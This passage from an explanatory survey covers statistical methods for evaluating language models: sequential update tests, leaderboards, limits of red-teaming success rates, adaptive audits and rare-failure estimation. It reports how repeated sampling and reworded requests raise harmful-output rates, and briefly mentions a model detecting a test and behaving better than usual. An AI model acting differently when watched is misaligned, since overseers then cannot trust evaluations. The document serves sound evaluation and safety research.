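These results need not contradict the four- to fivefold gains that Wu and colleagues reported for Factorized Active Querying, because the two methods place different requirements on the selection probabilities. Wu and colleagues fix the number of questions and use a normal approximation, so the width of their interval depends on the variance. A question with a small selection probability adds little to the variance if the model nearly always answers it as predicted.

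A gambler must stay solvent even if the prediction is wrong. When the least likely question has a share h of its probability under uniform querying, the largest safe bet that the accuracy is above m is

1/(m + 1/h)

For m = 50%, uniform querying allows a bet of up to 0.67. If the rule draws uniformly only 5% of the time, h can be as low as 0.05, and the limit falls to 0.049. With bets this small, the capital grows slowly even if no bad surprise occurs.

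The experiments differ too. Wu and colleagues used about 2,200 real models and banks of roughly 10,000 questions, and their comparison baseline probably exaggerates the gain. Hsu and Shekhar used simulated models, including several that the earlier results predicted badly. The studies don't contradict each other, but a team that wants to be able to stop at any point shouldn't expect the savings measured at a fixed number of questions.

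### Deciding whether an update is an improvement

A developer who frequently updates a model has to decide each time whether the new version is better. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) propose a method for this, called SOLD, in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. Each prompt scores 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score, θ, over a fixed pool of prompts is the change in accuracy. The developer sets a tolerance δ, and SOLD classifies the change as an improvement (θ above δ), a decline (θ below −δ) or negligible (θ between −δ and δ).

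SOLD runs four one-sided tests at once, with these hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Decision if the labels reject it |
|---|---|
| θ is at most δ | Improved |
| θ is at least −δ | Worsened |
| θ is at least δ | Negligible, if the labels also reject the next one |
| θ is at most −δ | Negligible, if the labels also reject the previous one |

Whatever the value of θ, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true hypotheses. Each test rejects its hypothesis only when its capital reaches 40, and the chance of this is at most 2.5% if the hypothesis is true. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore at most 5%, no matter when labelling stops.

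A judge's predictions help choose which prompts to label, and they also enter the estimate, as in prediction-powered inference. Zhou and colleagues show why Neyman allocation, which gives the smallest variance, can be a bad choice here. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a certain prompt correctly. The predicted score is close to 1, but the label could still be −1, almost 2 points lower. Neyman allocation rarely selects such a prompt, so its label would have a large weight if it were selected, and the gambler has to bet very little.

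If half the prompts in a pool are like this one, the judge is undecided on the other half, and δ is 5 points, uniform sampling allows a bet about four times as large as Neyman allocation does. SOLD instead gives every prompt a minimum selection probability proportional to how far its label could fall below the prediction. Within those limits, it chooses the probabilities that make the capital grow fastest.

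The table shows the average number of labels that other methods needed, as a multiple of the number SOLD needed. The simulations had 3,000 prompts. The real data came from four language model updates on MMLU-Pro, each at two tolerances, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge.

| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling with the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
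| Uniform sampling without the judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation with the judge | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Uniform sampling is again a strong baseline, provided the estimate uses the judge's predictions. Those predictions account for most of the saving on MMLU-Pro, and the choice of prompts accounts for a smaller part. A more accurate judge can make Neyman allocation worse. In the hardest simulated case, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels when the judge was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 when it was 99.9% accurate.

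SOLD made no wrong decision in any run on MMLU-Pro or on EVOUNA, a collection of answers from question-answering systems. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a run that labels every prompt on which the versions could differ is certain to decide correctly. In the EVOUNA cases where the update was a real improvement, it exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, and labelling every prompt on which the versions could differ would have taken less than twice as many labels as SOLD used. SOLD needed about twice as many labels when the judge was severely overconfident, unless it refitted the judge's probabilities as labels arrived.

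The 5% limit applies to a single update. If each of 20 independent decisions had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 64%. For a series of tests, Zhou and colleagues suggest using each test's final capital in procedures that limit the expected share of false discoveries.

### Leaderboards that anyone may check at any time

A leaderboard involves many comparisons between models, and its results are checked many times. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both with a method called BB-EDGE. All models answer the whole benchmark repeatedly, and after each complete run the leaderboard shows which models are demonstrably better than which others, though some pairs may remain unresolved.

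For each ordered pair of models A and B, the method tests the hypothesis that A's expected score on this benchmark exceeds B's by at most a chosen margin, which may be zero. It keeps the *family-wise error rate* at or below 5%. Here, that rate is the chance that the leaderboard ever shows a false lead, across all pairs and all runs.

Each hypothesis has its own e-process. With ten models there are 90 hypotheses, so a simple Bonferroni correction would require a capital of 20 × 90, or 1,800. BB-EDGE's less strict threshold is 20 plus the total amount by which the weaker e-processes fall short of 20. If 45 hypotheses have a capital near zero and the rest have a high capital, the threshold is about 920.

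Model A may be better on some questions and worse on others, with no difference on average. A gambler who bets more on the questions where A does well would then make money even though the hypothesis of no average difference is true. Gao and colleagues prove that stakes proportional to each question group's share of the benchmark prevent this. In their simulations, a method designed for a stream of independent, similar items produced false findings that one model was ahead when the models' relative strengths varied between questions.

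On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, BB-EDGE resolved 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after two complete runs. The fastest alternative with the same guarantee needed six runs, so BB-EDGE used 67% fewer queries. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, BB-EDGE identified the best four models after 4 runs instead of 17. In both cases, however, Gao and colleagues made the alternative by replacing BB-EDGE's variance-based bound with one like Hoeffding's, so the reductions measure the benefit of a better bound rather than an advantage over existing leaderboards.

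The speed also depends on assuming independence, which can't be confirmed from the scores. BB-EDGE treats repeated runs as independent, and on GSM8K it also treats the answers to different questions within a run as independent. Runs with different random seeds may still be dependent, for example if they share a cache. Treating each complete run as one observation is safer but much slower. On ACEBench, this approach could not identify the best four models within 20 runs.

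Finally, the guarantee applies only to the questions tested. After 20 runs on GSM8K, BB-EDGE certified that Granite-4.1-8B was better than Phi-4, although the difference was only 0.71 points, or about nine of the 1,319 problems. Suppose that only one of the models reliably solved each problem in 5% of the set, and that they performed equally on the rest. The choice of problems alone would then give the difference a standard error of about 0.6 points. The lead would be real on GSM8K but could easily disappear on another set of similar problems.

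## What can be concluded from prompts found by red-teaming or other unrecorded search?

Almost every interval so far assumes that the evaluator selected items or outputs at random. In *red-teaming*, people or programs instead search for prompts that make a model misbehave, following whatever looks promising. Such a search can prove that a failure exists but can't show how often the model fails for ordinary users, and the worst result it finds usually looks worse than it is.

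### Why an attack success rate is not a failure rate

Red-teamers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that they got the model to comply with. Suppose a team tries 200 prompts on a chat model and gets harmful answers to 60 of them, a rate of 30%. Inverse-probability weighting can't convert this into a failure rate on users' prompts, because nobody knows how likely the team was to try any particular prompt. For most ordinary prompts, such as a request for a recipe, the probability was zero. The team could have found the same 60 failures whether the model fails on 0.01% of users' prompts or on 20%.

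*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that finding no failures also puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless the evaluator assumes some link between the test prompts and users' prompts.

Even a comparison of two success rates can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a success rate needs a stated estimand, including what counts as success, which distribution of requests it covers and what the testers may do. They examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method picked the most promising of 392 outputs per request, while the second used one. A model that complies with a request 1% of the time has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 outputs.

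Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study, which had reported that one model complied with 31% of them when asked once, without any attack. When they sampled 50 outputs per request, again without an attack, the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. (Their judge and sampling settings were different, so the extra tries may not explain the whole increase.)

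### What a found prompt establishes

A single harmful output proves that the model can produce it, however the tester found the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as this kind of "existence proof" and does not try to measure a rate.

The tester can also estimate how often the failure recurs on that prompt. Suppose 23 of 100 new outputs are harmful. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the model's failure rate on this prompt, with the same settings, is 15.2% to 32.5%. If the prompt makes up one in 10,000 of the prompts that users send, the lower limit implies that at least 0.0015% of all outputs are harmful. Failures on other prompts would add to this rate, but results from this prompt alone give no useful upper limit on it.

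### The worst of 50 prompts

The 100 outputs have to be new because of the *winner's curse*, the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be exaggerated. Suppose a red team has 50 prompts, the model fails on each of them 10% of the time, and the team tries each prompt 20 times. Some prompts will have more failures than others by chance alone. The table shows how often the worst-looking prompt has a given number of failures.

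| Failures on the worst prompt | Observed rate | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 20% or less | 11% |
| 5 | 25% | 46% |
| 6 | 30% | 32% |
| 7 or more | 35% or more | 11% |

The worst prompt's observed failure rate averages 27%, while its true rate is 10%. Its Clopper-Pearson interval excludes the true rate in 43% of searches, compared with about 1% for a prompt chosen in advance. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, explains that we are most likely to select a candidate when its result is unusually high. More tries per prompt reduce the bias but don't remove it. With 200 tries per prompt, the worst prompt would still show a failure rate of about 15%.

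Sampling new outputs solves the problem. If the team picks the worst prompt and samples 100 new outputs from it, 10 will be harmful on average, because the luck that led to the prompt's selection doesn't carry over. If exactly 10 are harmful, the interval is 4.9% to 17.6%. The team has to leave the first 20 outputs out of the estimate, because including them would raise the average estimate to 12.9%.

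If nobody can sample new outputs, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model, the team can apply a Bonferroni correction for the 50 prompts by using a 99.9% interval for each. For 5 failures in 20, this interval runs from 3.5% to 64%. The correction also requires knowing how many prompts the team tried, so a red team that kept only its successes can't apply it.

Other corrections give narrower intervals by focusing on the winner. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the selection and accounts for it in the interval. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) argues that such randomness makes the selected candidate worse, and instead provides intervals for the exact winner.

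### Winning models and tuned prompts

The top score on a leaderboard is also an extreme value selected from many scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the researchers estimate that selection inflated this score by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

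Xu and colleagues' correction re-draws 268 of the 500 tasks, with repeats allowed, and ranks the models again. It then measures how far the new leader's score on the re-drawn tasks exceeds its score on all 500. This excess is averaged over many re-draws and multiplied by √(268/500). To check the method, they selected leaders on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It doesn't correct for developers tuning their models to the benchmark.

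A developer who tries many prompts for one model and reports the best score has the same problem. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze a shortlist of prompts and score them on new items. They repeatedly split these items into a part that sets a weight for each prompt and a part that measures performance. But in their main experiments the weights are almost equal, and a prompt that scores 80% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 70%. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which may be well below the performance of the prompt the developer will use.

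### Reusing one test set during development

Developers often use the same test set for months to decide which changes to keep, and scores on it gradually drift upwards. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75% and it also scores 75% on a test of 400 questions. The developer tries 20 changes that don't affect true accuracy. Each change makes about 20 right answers wrong and about 20 wrong answers right. The best of the 20 versions will score about 78% on average. If the developer keeps it and tries 20 more changes of the same kind, the score will reach nearly 80%. The ordinary 95% interval then runs from about 76% to 84% and excludes the true 75%. This can happen even if the model never trains on the test questions.

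The guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds again on a fresh holdout, a set of items that played no part in development, but only for a version that the developer fixed before seeing any holdout scores. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and moving each one to development use after a round of testing.

How far a score can be from its true value depends on whether earlier scores influence later versions. If a developer fixes 1,000 versions in advance and tests them all on 10,000 items, Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction puts every score within 2.3 points of its true value with 95% probability. If the developer sees each score before designing the next version, the possible error is much larger. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a proof that someone who deliberately exploits the scores can gain an amount that grows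 with √(k/n), where k is the number of versions and n the number of items, which here is on the order of 30 points.

*Reusable-holdout* methods limit this error by controlling what the developer learns. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced one called Thresholdout. The developer has full access to a training set, while a program keeps the holdout hidden. For each version, the program compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

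The noise prevents any single holdout item from affecting the answers much, a property called *differential privacy*, so the developer can't learn enough about particular items to exploit them. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), noise-based methods can answer quadratically more questions than the standard method in the worst case. If the standard method could safely answer 100 questions, a noise-based one could answer on the order of 10,000.

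The guaranteed accuracy can still be too low to tell similar models apart. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a bound for Thresholdout in which the margin of error at 95% confidence is at least 4.5 times the threshold. With a threshold of 1 point, the bound therefore guarantees at best that the answers are within 4.5 points of the truth.

### How much has reuse inflated scores?

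In practice, the effect seems to be much smaller than the worst case. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. The new sets followed the original collection procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

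Reuse probably explains little of this drop. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, so reuse should have hurt them most on the new ones. Instead, their scores dropped less than those of older models, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Much of the ImageNet gap seems to have come from the replication itself, because selecting images using noisy human judgements made the new set harder than intended. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) corrected for this and reduced the gap from 11.7 to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

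Other tests gave similar results. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites a replication of the MNIST digit-recognition test that found no overfitting, and *The Benchmark Lottery* cites an analysis of Kaggle competitions that found no significant overfitting in classification contests. One likely reason is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes. Their scores therefore differ less by chance, so choosing the best model biases its score less.

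This evidence comes largely from image classifiers whose developers were not trying to exploit the test set. An automated agent that tries thousands of versions could get closer to the worst case. Test questions can also end up in a language model's training data, which is a different problem, and a reusable holdout can't help once its questions have leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked at 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers.

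### An audit with two hypotheses

A search for failures can support a statistical conclusion if the evaluator tests whether the model performs badly on any large group of prompts, rather than estimating how often it fails. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test. At each step, an auditor, either a person or a program, chooses a group based on earlier results, draws a random prompt from it and labels the model's output. The table gives the two hypotheses for groups that make up at least 5% of use and a required pass rate of 85%.

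| Hypothesis | Claim | Conclusion if the labels reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | Every such group has a pass rate of at least 85% | The model has a failing group |
| The auditor's | From label m at the latest, every group the auditor chooses has a pass rate below 85% | The model has passed this audit |

The number m is the auditor's budget for finding a failing group. Each hypothesis has an e-process, which is the gambler's capital from the previous section. A hypothesis is rejected when the labels bring its capital to 20.

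Suppose the auditor bets against the model's hypothesis by assuming the chosen groups have a pass rate of 65%. Each failure multiplies the capital by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and each pass multiplies it by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. With 8 failures in 20 labels, the capital is 35, which is enough to reject the hypothesis. An ordinary test of a single group, with the number of labels fixed at 20 in advance, would reject it with 7 failures.

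Zhou and colleagues also offer bets that adapt to the observed failure rate. Their best version also spreads the capital over many possible starting times, because an auditor may need a while to find a failing group.

The gambler can't start betting against the auditor's hypothesis until label m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because the auditor might still find a failing group. From label m, the gambler bets that the pass rate is above 85%. If the bet assumes 95%, each pass multiplies the capital by 1.12 and each failure by 0.33, so 27 passes in a row would be enough to reject the hypothesis.

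The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the total chance of wrongly rejecting a true one is at most 5%. But both can be false if a failing group exists and the auditor doesn't settle on it. The model can then pass the audit without any statistical error. Zhou and colleagues' main theorem excludes this case for an auditor who always ends up choosing failing groups if any exist. With such an auditor, exactly one hypothesis is true as m grows without limit, so passing the audit means the model has no failing group.

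### Results of the simulated audits

Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's answers to 448 science questions from GPQA. In the worst version, its accuracy was 25% to 40% in chemistry and at least 85% in biology and physics. An adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after each label to predict where the model would fail. Each audit used up to 250 labels, and the researchers repeated each setting 100 times. Adaptive auditors detected the failing group far more often than designs fixed in advance, which frequently passed a faulty model.

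Zhou and colleagues say an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. The closest figure they report, 15 to 25, is for an "oracle" auditor that already knew which group was failing. It therefore shows how quickly the test can confirm a correct suspicion, without counting the search needed to find an unknown failure.

They also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human reviewers was 88% overall and ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor didn't know the categories' accuracy but learned to concentrate on the weak ones, and the adaptive bets again did best. The search was fairly easy because 11 of the 28 categories were below the required 83%.

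### Do the audit's conditions hold?

The guarantee against false alarms requires random draws within each chosen group. Suppose a bank has 10,000 prompts and the model always fails on 50 of them. Even the worst group of 500 prompts then has a failure rate of only 10%, so the model meets the 85% standard. Drawing at random from that group is a fair bet, but an auditor who labels the individual prompts they predict will fail might get four failures in a row, which would raise the capital to 30 and wrongly reject the hypothesis that the model meets the standard.

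The GPQA experiment did not strictly follow this condition, because its auditor usually chose the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy and then removed it from the pool. Zhou and colleagues report no false alarms in a simulation of a model without a failing group, but that model had at least an 85% chance of answering each question correctly. Picking particular questions therefore couldn't cause extra false alarms, so the result doesn't show that the method is safe when the condition fails.

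Auditors who write their own test prompts don't meet the condition either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion then applies to the prompts the auditor tends to generate, and that the failing group may make up a smaller share of real use than the chosen minimum. An auditor who has a large sample of real prompts can describe a group in words, check that it makes up at least 5% of the sample, and use a random number generator to pick a prompt from that group.

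The definition of a group is also broad, because any 5% of prompts counts, even if they have nothing in common. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a group can be chosen to include as many of its failing prompts as possible. The hypothesis about the model is then true only if at most 0.75% (15% of 5%) of all prompts fail. A model that fails on 2% of prompts, scattered across unrelated topics, would violate it, although most people wouldn't say it has a failing group.

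The condition that the auditor will eventually find any failing group is harder to check. The theorem doesn't specify how many labels are enough, so passing an audit of 250 labels doesn't prove that no failing group exists. In the simulations, weak auditors often passed faulty models.

An evaluator can measure the strength of a search by running it on models with known faults. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends such a *positive control* and notes that few laboratories report one. Suppose a search finds a failure in 90% of faulty models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing then divides the odds that the model is faulty by nine. If the search instead reported failures in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would divide the odds by only 1.5.

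In this calculation the whole search counts as one trial, even if it included 100 prompts, because each prompt depended on the earlier results. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different tester or random seed and no knowledge of the first search. The control can also overstate the strength of the search if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

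## How are failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample estimated?

A search can find a rare failure but can't measure its rate, and a random sample can measure the rate only if it contains some failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 outputs, the opening example's sample of 10,400 outputs would contain no failures about 90% of the time. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 0.03%, or 29 times the true rate. Several methods can do better with a similar number of outputs, but their error bars are much less reliable than those for ordinary samples.

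### The cost of plain sampling

For rare failures the useful measure of precision is the *relative standard error*, the standard error divided by the rate. With n outputs and a small failure rate p, it is about

1 / √(np)

The relative standard error of the estimated failure rate depends only on np, the expected number of failures in the sample. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 failures, which means 10 million outputs at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the same precision requires about 100 billion outputs at a rate of one in a billion.

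Rare failures matter because people use language models on such a large scale. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 25,000 failures a day, and even a rate of 1 in a billion would mean two or three.

### One prompt or many?

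A rare failure can come from an unusual prompt or from an unlikely output to an ordinary prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied unusual prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, the starting point for most later work. Their model always outputs its most probable next token, so only the prompt is random, and the estimand is a rate over a stated distribution of prompts. Most of the 2026 studies instead fix one prompt and estimate how often the model's randomly sampled outputs fail.

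A precise failure rate for one prompt is weak evidence of the rate over all prompts. Suppose the model fails 1% of the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, but an evaluator who measures the rate exactly on each of 100 random prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures.

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change how often a model produces harmful outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings of each. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated rate of harmful outputs was about 1 in 8 million for the original and 28% for the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the difference, but plain sampling confirmed that harmful outputs were much more common with the worst rewordings.

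Angell and colleagues use the failure rates of tested prompts to forecast the highest failure rate among n new ones. If a share F of prompts have a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one new prompt exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.9% and 1,000 new prompts, that chance is 63%. Their forecasts were close to the truth when they randomly assigned 30% of a set of reworded requests to testing and used the other 70% to represent deployment. But rewordings of the same request appeared in both groups, so this is evidence about new wordings, not new kinds of request.

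### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which failures are more common. It then corrects for the difference with weights. Write p(y) for the probability that the model under test produces output y, q(y) for its probability under the proposal, and s(y) for the score, which is 1 for a failure. With n outputs from the proposal, the estimate is

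estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(y) s(y), with w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

This is inverse-probability weighting again, and it is unbiased for the same reason. q(y) cancels in the expected value of each term, which leaves Σ p(y) s(y), the failure rate. The proof requires q(y) to be above zero for every failing output the model can produce, which is called the *support condition*. If it doesn't hold, the sum leaves out some failures and the estimate is too low on average.

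Language models suit this method because they assign an exact probability to every output, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore a product of ratios, one per token. The probabilities have to describe the model as deployed, including its temperature setting.

In a toy example, the model has two failing outputs, A and B, with a combined rate of 10 in a million. The table shows two proposals.

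| Output | Model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 | 50% | 0.000004 |
| B | 8 in a million | 40% | 0.00002 | 8 in a million | 1 |
| All harmless outputs | 99.999% | 50% | 2 | about 50% | 2 |

If A consists of two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 and the good proposal gives 0.5 and 0.2, then A's weight is (0.001/0.5) × (0.002/0.2), or 0.00002.

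In a sample of 400 outputs from the good proposal, about 200 are failures. The estimate is 200/400 × 0.00002, which is 10 in a million, with a standard error of 0.5 in a million. Plain sampling would need 40 million outputs for the same precision.

### A missed route to the failure

The poor proposal makes A very common but leaves B as rare as before. It meets the support condition, so the estimate is unbiased. But over 99% of samples of 400 contain no B, and they give an estimate of about 2 in a million, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 2.2 in a million, when the true rate is 10 in a million. About one sample in 300 does contain B, whose weight of 1 raises the estimate to 2,500 in a million. These rare overestimates bring the average over all samples up to the true rate. The true standard error is 141 in a million, over 1,000 times the standard error calculated from a typical sample.

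Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of this error. The squared relative standard error is

(1 − r + v) / (n × r)

where r is the share of the proposal's outputs that fail, and v is the variance of the weights among failing outputs, divided by their squared average. Both proposals have an r of about 50%, but v is zero for the good one and about 40,000 for the poor one. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so building this proposal requires knowing the answer.

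Long outputs make the weights harder to control. If a proposal makes each token of a 500-token failure 1% less likely than the model does, that output's weight is about 150.

### Why the usual checks miss it

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size calculated from the weights of the failing outputs. In a typical sample from the poor proposal, every failing output is A, so these weights are equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues use this diagnostic while fitting their proposals but warn that it can't rule out a missing route. Another check is whether the weights of all outputs average about 1, and the poor proposal passes that too.

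Drawing half the outputs from the original model limits every weight to 2. The same remedy stabilised active inference, but it helps little here because a weight of 2 is still 200,000 times the failure rate. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models token by token. This guarantees that the support condition holds, but with an equal mixture, the limit on the weight doubles with each token.

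Comparing estimates from proposals built in different ways is more informative. If the estimates differ by more than their error bars allow, at least one proposal has probably missed a route to failure, though they may also agree because they all missed the same one. A large plain sample is a stronger check. In the toy example, a million ordinary outputs would contain about ten failures, while the poor proposal's estimate predicts two.

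### How well has importance sampling worked?

Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when asked once at temperature zero, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random outputs. With importance sampling, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs to match the estimates from plain sampling, and they report estimating rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

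The evidence for that last claim is weaker, because the plain samples used for comparison had only 10,000 outputs per request. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size contains one failure on average, and 37% of samples contain none. The comparison excluded requests with no observed failure, which makes the remaining reference rates about 58% too high on average.

Yang and colleagues obtained reference rates by choosing simpler failures, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a short text. Ordinary outputs can be used to estimate the rate of such a failure even if the token never appears in them, because the evaluator can add up the probability that it would have come next at each position. The resulting reference rates were as low as one in a billion, with relative standard errors of around 1% for the rarest events.

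They tested 319 such events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For GPT-2 texts of 50 tokens and rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 outputs from the proposal gave an estimate within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of repeats. Plain sampling needed 92 million outputs, roughly the sample size at which 95% of samples contain at least one failure. A factor of ten is a loose standard, but it may be enough to decide whether a risk needs attention.

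The proposal also has to be fitted, which took 38,400 outputs for the single-token events. The next table shows the gain over plain sampling for GPT-2 producing three given words in order within ten tokens. A total gain below 1 means plain sampling was more efficient.

| Failure rate | Gain in outputs alone | Gain including fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 12 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 113 | 0.4 |
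| 3 in 100,000 | 388 | 1.4 |
| 6 in a million | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 in a million | 2,090 | 35 |

The gains were smaller when the three words could appear in any order, because the proposal then has to cover more ways of producing them. Harmful behaviour can arise in many more ways than that, so these figures probably overstate how much the method would help in safety tests.

### Splitting

*Splitting* methods need no proposal. Every token comes from the original model, and the evaluator changes only how many continuations each partial output gets.

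The *weighted ensemble*, the version that Liu and colleagues adapted from physics, might start with 100 outputs that each carry a weight of 1%. After a few tokens, the evaluator pauses and groups the outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose 98 seem low-risk and 2 seem high-risk. The evaluator then draws 50 copies from each group, with replacement, and divides the group's total weight equally among its copies. Each low-risk copy now carries 1.96% and each high-risk copy 0.04%. If only 5 copies end in failure, all of them high-risk, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. Repeating the regrouping several times lets the evaluator measure much lower rates.

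The estimate is unbiased even when the grouping is poor. A partial output with weight w, in a group with total weight W, has a w/W chance of being picked in each of the group's n draws, and each copy gets a weight of W/n. Its copies therefore have a total weight of n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w on average. Many of the final outputs share the same beginning, so they are not independent, and the safest way to get a standard error is to repeat the whole procedure several times.

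A poor grouping can make splitting worse than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model continues one prompt with toxic text, using 14,336 outputs per run. The reference rate was 1.24 in 100,000. The table gives their results over 40 runs and the plain-sampling figures implied by the reference rate.

| Method | Standard deviation of the estimate | Runs with an estimate of zero |
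|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.9 in 100,000 | 84% |
| Splitting, best grouping | 2.0 in 100,000 | 3% |
| Splitting, grouped by toxicity score only | 4.8 in 100,000 | 6% |
| Splitting, grouped at random | 7.0 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 3.7 in 100,000 | 11% |

The best grouping used the model's internal state early on and switched to the toxicity score once there was enough text to judge. It was as precise as plain sampling with about twice as many outputs, but its standard deviation was still larger than the rate itself. Random grouping had the largest reported effective sample size, although its estimate was nearly always zero. Importance sampling estimates varied more than plain sampling estimates would have, but they were usually nonzero, which matters to someone who wants the right order of magnitude.

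The study can't rank the methods by accuracy. The reference rate comes from about 13 failures in a million outputs, so it has a relative standard error of 28%, and the averages over 40 runs are also noisy.

One advantage of splitting is that its samples can still give accurate estimates if the definition of failure is later broadened. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. Reusing the splitting samples gave estimates between 28 and 33 in 100,000, while reusing samples from two proposal-based methods gave 11 and 12, because those methods' proposals rarely produced the kinds of text that the lower threshold added.

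### Extrapolating from activations

Even if no search can find a failing prompt, an evaluator might still estimate the failure rate from the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while producing an output. Wu and Hilton illustrate the idea with a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. We can still get the right probability for that output by treating the function as random.

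One extrapolation method records the final activations for n random prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the rare token. For example, 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

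Wu and Hilton compared methods for estimating the rates of rare outputs in transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight artificial prompt distributions and output tokens that occurred at rates between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling over prompts did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. But before scoring each method, they adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an evaluator wouldn't know.

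Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a score that doesn't need this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no failing prompt for the rarest tokens and so estimated zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate.

They also proposed applying splitting to activations. The method raises a threshold in steps and estimates the failure rate by multiplying together the shares of activations that pass at each step. If 10% pass at each of five steps, the estimate is 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 independent draws per step, its relative standard error would be 21%, compared with about 450% for an estimate from 5,000 outputs sampled directly.

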